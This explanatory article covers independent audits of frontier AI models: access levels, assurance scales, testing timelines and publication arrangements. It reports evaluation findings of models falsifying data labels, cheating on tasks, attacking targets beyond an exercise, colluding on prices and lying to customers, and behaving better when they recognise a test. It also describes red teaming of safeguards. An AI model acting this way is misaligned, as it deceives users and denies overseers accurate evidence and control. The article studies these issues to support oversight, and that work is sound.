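# Independent audits of AI models: what they examine, what is published and how the results are used

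## What is an independent audit of an AI model?

In an independent audit of an AI model, an organisation outside the company that built the model checks that company's claims or practices against stated criteria, using confidential information where necessary. The models discussed here are the large general-purpose ones behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers already run many tests themselves, for example to see whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. They report the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its capabilities, risks and tests. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they use evidence to argue how dangerous their models are.

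A developer has a financial interest in how its model is assessed, and much of the evidence stays inside the company, so there is demand for outsiders to check. But people use the word "audit" for anything from a few days of test questions to a review of a company's whole safety operation, and these deserve very different amounts of trust.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as its broadest term, meaning any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. An assessment may involve evaluation, which measures or analyses something, or verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, or both. The paper defines an "audit" as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and can then assure others that the information is accurate or that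 the organisation meets the relevant standards. For the most capable models, its definition also requires the auditor to have deep access to non-public information. The paper states that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The boundary is not sharp, however, because the paper also counts one review from that year among the first audits at the lowest of its AI Assurance Levels, a proposed four-step scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

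"Third-party assessment" is a safer term than "audit" for most existing work, because it covers any examination by an outside organisation, from a single test to a full audit. The outside organisation is called the evaluator or, in some developers' documents, the "assessor".

### Testing, checking, auditing, attacking, certifying

Most third-party work is testing, in which an evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and analyses what it does. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes the evaluator's July 2026 tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during or after training.

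A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a safe result does not prove that it is unable to. The evaluator may have prompted the model poorly, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Even a clear result may not apply in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

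Some audits instead check a developer's claim, which means examining an argument. In May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of AI systems that do research and development themselves. METR published a review of the text it first received and an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Verification of specific claims was still uncommon at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues attributed this partly to developers' claims often being too vague to verify.

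An audit against a standard is possible only if the standard already exists. Information security has several, and some leading AI developers hire conventional auditors to examine them under SOC 2, a framework from the American accounting profession for judging how a company protects its customers' data. No standard as mature exists for dangers specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so a developer could pass a SOC 2 audit without anyone having examined those dangers.

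Certification ends with a certificate from an accredited body. Anthropic holds one under ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for how an organisation governs its AI work. The certificate covers the company's management system and does not assess any particular Claude model.

Finally, in red teaming, outsiders try to get past a system's safeguards as a malicious user might, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses before someone exploits them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. Red teaming and testing overlap in practice, since both involve trying things on a model to see how it responds. But testers want a fair measurement of what the model can do or tends to do, while a red team only needs to find one way past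 the safeguards.

### How developers classify the work

Developers have their own ways of classifying external assessments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's assessments into three types: independent evaluation, methodology review and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to answer a question about an AI model. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the questions included whether the model could work alone for long stretches, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave the evaluators early checkpoints. Those working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without its safety measures, because evaluators can't measure what a model knows if it refuses to answer. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought,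 the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI used methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released for anyone to download and train further. Because a malicious person might train the model to be dangerous, OpenAI tried to do so itself, to see whether the model could reach the level its safety framework rates "High" for biological or cyber risk. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so over several weeks OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

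Expert probing relies on specialists' judgement. OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because red teams stress-test particular safeguards, while the panel judged how useful the model's help would be.

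The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for these assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Confirmation means examining the tests that the developer has already done, and it can go about this in several ways:

- Replication runs the developer's tests again. It can expose scoring errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, but the evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure.
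- Methodology review asks whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz about pathogens might measure the ability to build a weapon, or only a general knowledge of microbiology. Reviewers who do not run the test will miss mistakes in how the developer ran it.
- Holistic review follows the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. Reviewers look for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. They work from documents, which describe how safeguards should operate and may not match how they do.

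In robustness work, evaluators check the developer's safety claims without using the developer's tests. They either run their own experiments or attack the safeguards. A conclusion is stronger if several teams reach it by different methods. Supplementation is closer to consultancy, because outside specialists design tests for the developer or help during busy periods.

The two schemes roughly correspond. OpenAI's independent evaluations are robustness work, its methodology reviews are confirmation, and expert probing is closest to supplementation. Both schemes also describe outside assessment from the developer's point of view. The Forum presents it as an aid to the developer's own risk process, with the developer choosing when it happens and how deep it goes, and explicitly leaves wider auditing and legal compliance out of its report. It even allows people inside the company to carry out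 an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests, which is a very loose use of "third-party". Brundage and colleagues focus instead on the needs of the users, insurers, investors and governments who have to decide whether to believe the developer.

### The evaluators and the footing they work on

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluators of the most capable models employed only a few hundred people full-time. Six names recur:

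- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests how well models act on their own and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research concentrates on deception and scheming.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, specialises in white-box evaluation, which inspects a model's internal workings. An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, assesses whether models could help someone cause biological harm.
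- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with over 100 technical staff, which makes it much larger than any of the nonprofits.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, with considerably less money, and tests models for risks to national security.

What outsiders can find out about a model depends on their access to it. Some request no special access and work from public products and published documents, as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models largely does when it grades developers on openness. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, quotes Anthropic's own publications on how the company gathers training data. This work doesn't need the developer's permission, but it is limited to what the developer discloses.

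An evaluator generally needs a voluntary agreement with the developer to examine a model more deeply. The two negotiate a contract, usually confidential, that sets what the evaluator may see and whether it has a publication right, meaning it can publish its findings without the developer's approval. The contract may also let the developer require redactions, the removal of specific information before publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

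NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. The Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which specifies when a developer must obtain an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. A developer that signs the code must obtain these assessments if it can find a qualified evaluator, and in return regulators presume that it complies with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

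Government institutes also test models, and OpenAI describes its agreements with two of them, CAISI and AISI, as voluntary. The institutes differ from other auditors in their expertise. Both have attacked Anthropic's safeguards at its invitation, and Anthropic says governments' knowledge of intelligence work and of how attackers operate helps them find weaknesses.

### From 2023 to now

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, in part because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests for dangerous abilities. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts that she started one by herself, called ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023. In the first half of 2023, her group tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* lists external red teaming among the promises the White House secured from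 the leading developers that July.

The promise left room for very limited testing. One critic observed in 2024 that external red teaming usually meant a few experts trying out a model for about ten hours each, whereas a serious set of evaluations took thousands of hours to build. The same critic complained that METR appeared to have had no special access to any new model since Claude 2, and that other evaluators had received little more. There were exceptions, such as Google DeepMind, which gave outside groups several weeks with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them switch off the safety filters, though their access was black-box.

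Evaluators' access has grown a great deal, so that complaint no longer describes the field. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and others had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. This makes METR an embedded evaluator, meaning that its staff work inside the developer. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and the research company Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the agreements can include access to source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

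Some of the old constraints remain. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that under the new agreements OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which employees they speak to. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

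Testing a model in the last weeks before its release may also be too late. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that public release is no longer the most important barrier to harm. Developers first use new models inside the company, known as internal deployment, and some evaluators now want to begin testing while a model is still in training.

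## What can an outside auditor examine, and with what access?

An outside auditor can examine a model, the safeguards around it, and the company that trains and runs it. Each requires its own evidence, and good evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is correct about the part examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. They want auditors to audit the whole company, although most assessments so far have covered only models.

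### From the model to the company

To measure a model's capabilities, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests for which OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions and supplied a helpful-only version of the model, known as "railfree". In one task, the model had to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The launch version refused. The railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, though its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out.

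*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that people testing the public version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could not fully evaluate it, because the system refused some of their prompts and passed others to a weaker model. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

Even with the right version, a score can depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, roughly how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it half the time. Some of the model's attempts counted as cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR scored those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it scored them as successes.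 The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. An evaluator who received only the pass marks, without a record of how the model earned them, could not have distinguished cheating from legitimate success.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Evaluators build a scenario, run it many times and count how often the model misbehaves. They also want to read the model's chain of thought, which helps them tell a deliberate act from a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AISI, which simulated difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The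 rate changed about thirtyfold with the wording, so a behavioural result depends on the scenario. AISI warned that it had tested only a small range of undesired behaviours and could have missed others.

To test safeguards, an evaluator needs the system the public will get, with every filter on. This is the opposite of the set-up for testing capabilities. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, after a limited release, the system refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. This kind of test measures how safeguards handle a fixed list of questions. Testing them against a determined attacker takes a red team, which works faster if it knows how the filters are built. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that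 OpenAI and Anthropic have given government teams such details, including known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assign.

A result about safeguards also goes out of date quickly. The developer can loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model without changing the model that the auditor tested. An auditor who wants a conclusion to stay valid has to keep checking that the system in use is still the one they examined.

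Internal deployment is harder to see from outside. Evaluators usually work through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model, so they see only the models the developer has chosen to offer. Developers also have research models, unreleased checkpoints, versions made for particular customers, and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal system. Records of how the company uses its computing hardware help, since a large training run or internal deployment should appear in them. OpenAI says its own rules required safeguards for using Astra inside the company, including encrypted checkpoints and a period of restricted use before most staff got access, but prompting Astra through an API would not confirm that these safeguards exist.

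Auditing information security also requires internal access. A company may protect its public API well but leave its stored model weights exposed, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading developers have already had AI research secrets stolen. To assess more than the API's security, an auditor needs the security documentation, a list of who can access the weights, and preferably the results from testers hired to try to break in.

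To examine a developer's risk argument, an auditor needs the unredacted text and the test results it relies on. Without them, the auditor can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as described, but not whether the description is accurate. For example, a developer might report only results obtained with safeguards on, which would understate how dangerous the model is if someone bypasses them. Full test reports and transcripts would reveal this. Evaluators have sometimes received much less. For one METR evaluation, OpenAI attested that the findings did not contradict its own internal results, but METR could not check this.

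Finally, an auditor may examine how the company decides to release a model. An auditor who has only the written policy can report that a release procedure exists. To check whether the company followed it, the auditor needs evidence from release checklists, decision records, logs of concerns that staff raised, and interviews across the safety, security and product teams.

### Three levels of access

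The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues try to define it for tests of dangerous capabilities. They divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels and match the levels to three standards named in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

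**AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. Before release, evaluators can send prompts to the model, to earlier checkpoints and to a version that doesn't refuse requests. They can read the chain of thought and turn the safety filters on and off. The developer also tells them which topics it excluded from the training data and describes the model's standing instructions, its tools and the safeguards around it. This is enough to find obvious dangers, but evaluators have to trust the developer's account of its own test results, and they can't look inside the model for anything their prompts fail to reveal.

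**AL2** is grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to change it. Evaluators can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), which may recover abilities that safety training has suppressed. They can also see log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, so they can estimate the chance of an answer without sampling until it appears. The developer describes its test methods in detail but does not have to hand over its full test reports or a breakdown of its training data, so evaluators must trust its account of both.

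**AL3** is white-box access. Evaluators can read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and inspect the safety filters separately. They get full test reports, a detailed account of the training data and the rules on which employees can use what. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results but acknowledge that it also carries the greatest risk of leaking trade secrets. AL3 covers access to a particular model, so an evaluator who has it might still not know what other models the company is running.

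In January 2026, the paper placed ordinary black-box testing at AL1. Developers had occasionally offered parts of AL2, such as fine-tuning, and the paper considered the whole level "clearly within reach". It found no public record of an outside evaluator using white-box access on a closed model, and no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 working days. These judgements rest on what companies had disclosed.

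The paper is unclear about how much time evaluators have at AL1. Its list of requirements for the level includes at least 20 working days, but its description says that evaluators lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones. If the list is right, an evaluator with every AL1 permission but only one week to use them does not meet the requirements for AL1.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the company as well as the model. They don't correspond to Charnock and colleagues' levels, despite the similar names. AAL-1 already includes access to logits (the raw scores a model uses to pick its next word), which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access.

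| Level | What the audit requires | What the reader must still take on trust | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | The company's own statements; that practice matches the documents; that there are no undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | That the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones; that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
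| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous work; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring tools work; that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent verification; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

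An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one in use and that the company followed its release procedure for it. Audits at these two levels can catch carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

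The paper places the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1. It recommends that level as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading few. The dates for the upper levels assume that serious investment starts soon, and the paper describes its costs as loose estimates. Several of its authors also work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the demand for deeper audits. The scale is still useful for checking which of the assumptions in the third column a report relies on.

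Some of the agreements that developers signed in autumn 2026 allow access to training data and source code, which goes beyond AAL-1. An audit reaches a higher level only if the auditors also use that access to repeat the company's tests and compare its records with what staff tell them.

### What more access buys

Both schemes assume that auditors do better work when they have more access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests this assumption and compares the value of more access with that of more data and computing power.

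In their set-up, an auditor wants to know a property ψ of a model, such as how differently it treats two groups of people. The auditor collects information S, for instance a set of queries and the model's responses. A probe, a small neural network h, turns this information into an estimate, h(S). The researchers know the true value of ψ, so they can score the estimate.

They then vary three resources:

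- access, ℓ, is how much of the model the probe can see, starting with its output and moving inward layer by layer;
- data, n, is the number of queries;
- compute, p, is the number of parameters in the probe.

For each combination r = (ℓ, n, p), they train probes of various designs and keep the best score, P(r). Combinations with equal scores form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If one curve includes both a point with much data and little access and a point with little data and much access, the auditor can use more of one to make up for less of the other. P(r) is a lower bound on the achievable score, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

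The first of their three tasks was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and A marks the group. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them can estimate it.

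In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Probes are measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data helped little, so for this kind of cheating an auditor can't make up for lack of access by asking more questions.

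Goyal and colleagues studied lie detection using four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access again mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from the single hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035.

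These high scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, where the model had been instructed to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new lies, possibly because they had learned peculiarities of the training examples. An auditor looks for lies that nobody has labelled in advance, so 0.67 is the more relevant score.

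These results probably don't settle the argument over access. Two of the three tasks use tiny models with five inputs, and the paper uses "compute" to mean the size of the probe, whereas evaluators who complain about compute usually mean the cost of running a huge model thousands of times. The contour plots also show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which inflates the scores. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt any rule that requires the same access for every audit. A fairness audit may need more queries but no access to the model's internals, while an auditor who suspects tampering needs that access.

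### How a rare failure goes unseen

Astra's system card contains figures that show how much the number of runs matters. Apollo Research put the model in a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Suppose that this is the true rate, that runs are independent, and that an evaluator has time for only 100. The chance that all of them look clean is

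(1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 0.84.

So the evaluator would see no falsification about five times out of six. With 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it is still 18%, and the evaluator would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A common failure is much easier to catch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of the same task, and at that rate ten runs would include at least one case almost 99% of the time.

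A standard rule of thumb says that if no failures appear in n runs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the evaluator can therefore report only that the rate is probably below 3%, which is nearly 18 times the actual rate of 0.17%. Even the actual rate matters for a widely used product, because it would mean about 1,700 falsifications over a million such tasks.

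More runs don't help if the test never creates the conditions for the failure. Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified any data. By the same rule, an evaluator who had written only those prompts could have put the rate below 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate under the original prompt. Restricted access can have the same effect, because no number of runs will reveal a failure that occurs only in a version of the model the developer doesn't share.

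### Days or weeks

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published testing times. Its writer, miclchen, used Claude for the research and checked only some of the entries. The table shows a selection, with figures for GPT-6 Astra from NPR and OpenAI.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
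| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
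| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. None of these evaluations lasted that long, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The list omits evaluations of unpublished length, so it can't establish a trend, but nothing in it suggests that evaluators are getting more time before release.

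Many evaluators think they get too little time to test a model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expected the problem to get worse. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

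Developers have reasons to keep tests short, since long ones take up staff time and can delay a launch. The model may also change during a month of testing, so that the evaluators' report describes a version the developer never releases. Some questions don't need a month anyway. SecureBio (2026) had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April and showed that it beat every human expert on biology knowledge tests that SecureBio had already prepared. The same evaluation was less conclusive about multi-step tasks. A week seems to be long enough to run existing tests, but too short to investigate unexpected behaviour.

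Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that whether evaluations are sufficient also depends on how powerful the model is, what people use it for and who can access it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the rush on the companies having "all the bargaining power". Companies can also refuse testing altogether. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before.

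### Models that recognise the test

Models often notice that they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. This problem now affects most behavioural testing, and more time would not solve it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

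Apollo had only three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Reading the chain of thought does not reveal every case of test awareness. Anthropic examined the internals of its Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever they reasonably suspect test awareness. It also wants them to have any tool the developer uses to make a model treat a test as real.

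The case for examining a model's internals is strong, but Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection results are a reason to keep expectations modest. Their probes used the models' internals and still did badly on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. A detector for test awareness could fail in the same way on a new model or a new kind of test.

It is also hard to interpret a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercise was simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But AISI pointed to earlier security incidents in which other developers' models had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

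Results can fail to carry over for more ordinary reasons too. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that every step from a model to a full system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation, which is making evaluations less accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also doubts how far results generalise, but he thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal.

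Testing on real work is one way to narrow the gap. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to its last step, and had Astra continue from there with simulated tools. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had produced. An outside evaluator could run the same kind of test only if the developer shared its usage records, which neither AL1 nor AL2 includes.

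## Who decides what is published, and in what form?

An evaluator with special access to a model usually learns more than it can publish. The contract that provides the access also determines who writes the public account, who can remove material from it, and whether one is published at all.

### From silence to a full report

Outsiders may never learn that an assessment took place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename.

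Sometimes the evaluator, rather than the developer, wants secrecy. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine developers, OpenAI said that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave certain tests by CAISI and AISI as examples. The index found no public mention of outside testing before release for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, so readers can't tell whether nobody tested these models or somebody did and kept the results private. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, answered that it had commissioned no such tests.

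Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an accredited body found that the company's management system met the standard. It doesn't show what the auditors criticised or how close the decision was. Certification bodies issue certificates only to companies that pass, so a company without one may have failed or may never have applied.

Evaluators' results often reach the public as a short summary in the developer's system card. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has three such summaries, and Anthropic had a different amount of control over the wording of each.

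Anthropic wrote its own summary of the work of one company, Andon Labs. Andon had the model run a simulated vending-machine business and reported that it colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic included these findings but added that the test's instructions were unusually direct in inviting single-minded pursuit of profit. It published the UK AISI's own conclusions, including their limitations. AISI saw no sabotage of safety research, but warned that a model might sabotage it extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not getting caught.

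Apollo Research co-wrote the summary of its tests on Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and the model was released on 5 February. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It declined to give a formal assessment, and according to the summary, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 system cards to which it contributed between August 2024 and July 2026, and the entry for Opus 4.6 is the only one without a finding about the model.

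That statement is useful because without it, Anthropic could have written, truthfully, that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, and most readers would have taken this as good news. AISI's figure for how often the model mentioned being evaluated could also have misled readers on its own. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But it had not become worse at recognizing tests. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%.

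In an independent report, the evaluator sets out its own methods and reasoning, although the developer may have removed parts of them. For example, Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was missing from METR's report on GPT-5: details and exact wording from a checklist of assurances that OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to trust METR on that, but the list lets them judge whether the missing material could plausibly matter.

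Evaluators can most easily publish a full report, with nothing removed at the developer's request, when the developer had no part in the work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each evaluation it lists "partnership" or "no company involvement". The second group includes METR's early 2025 reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. METR needed nobody's approval for these, but it also had no inside information, so readers may learn less from a full report like this than from a redacted one by an evaluator with deeper access.

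Developers could give evaluators deep access and promise in advance to publish their independent report uncut. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute included this as a possible answer. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, selected it, along with three other arrangements that it did not explain. The company also declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders could not easily find out whether such a report existed.

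For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), then a public report that no company had the right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after they commented. They could still redact or anonymise details about themselves, and could have left partway through without any public notice.

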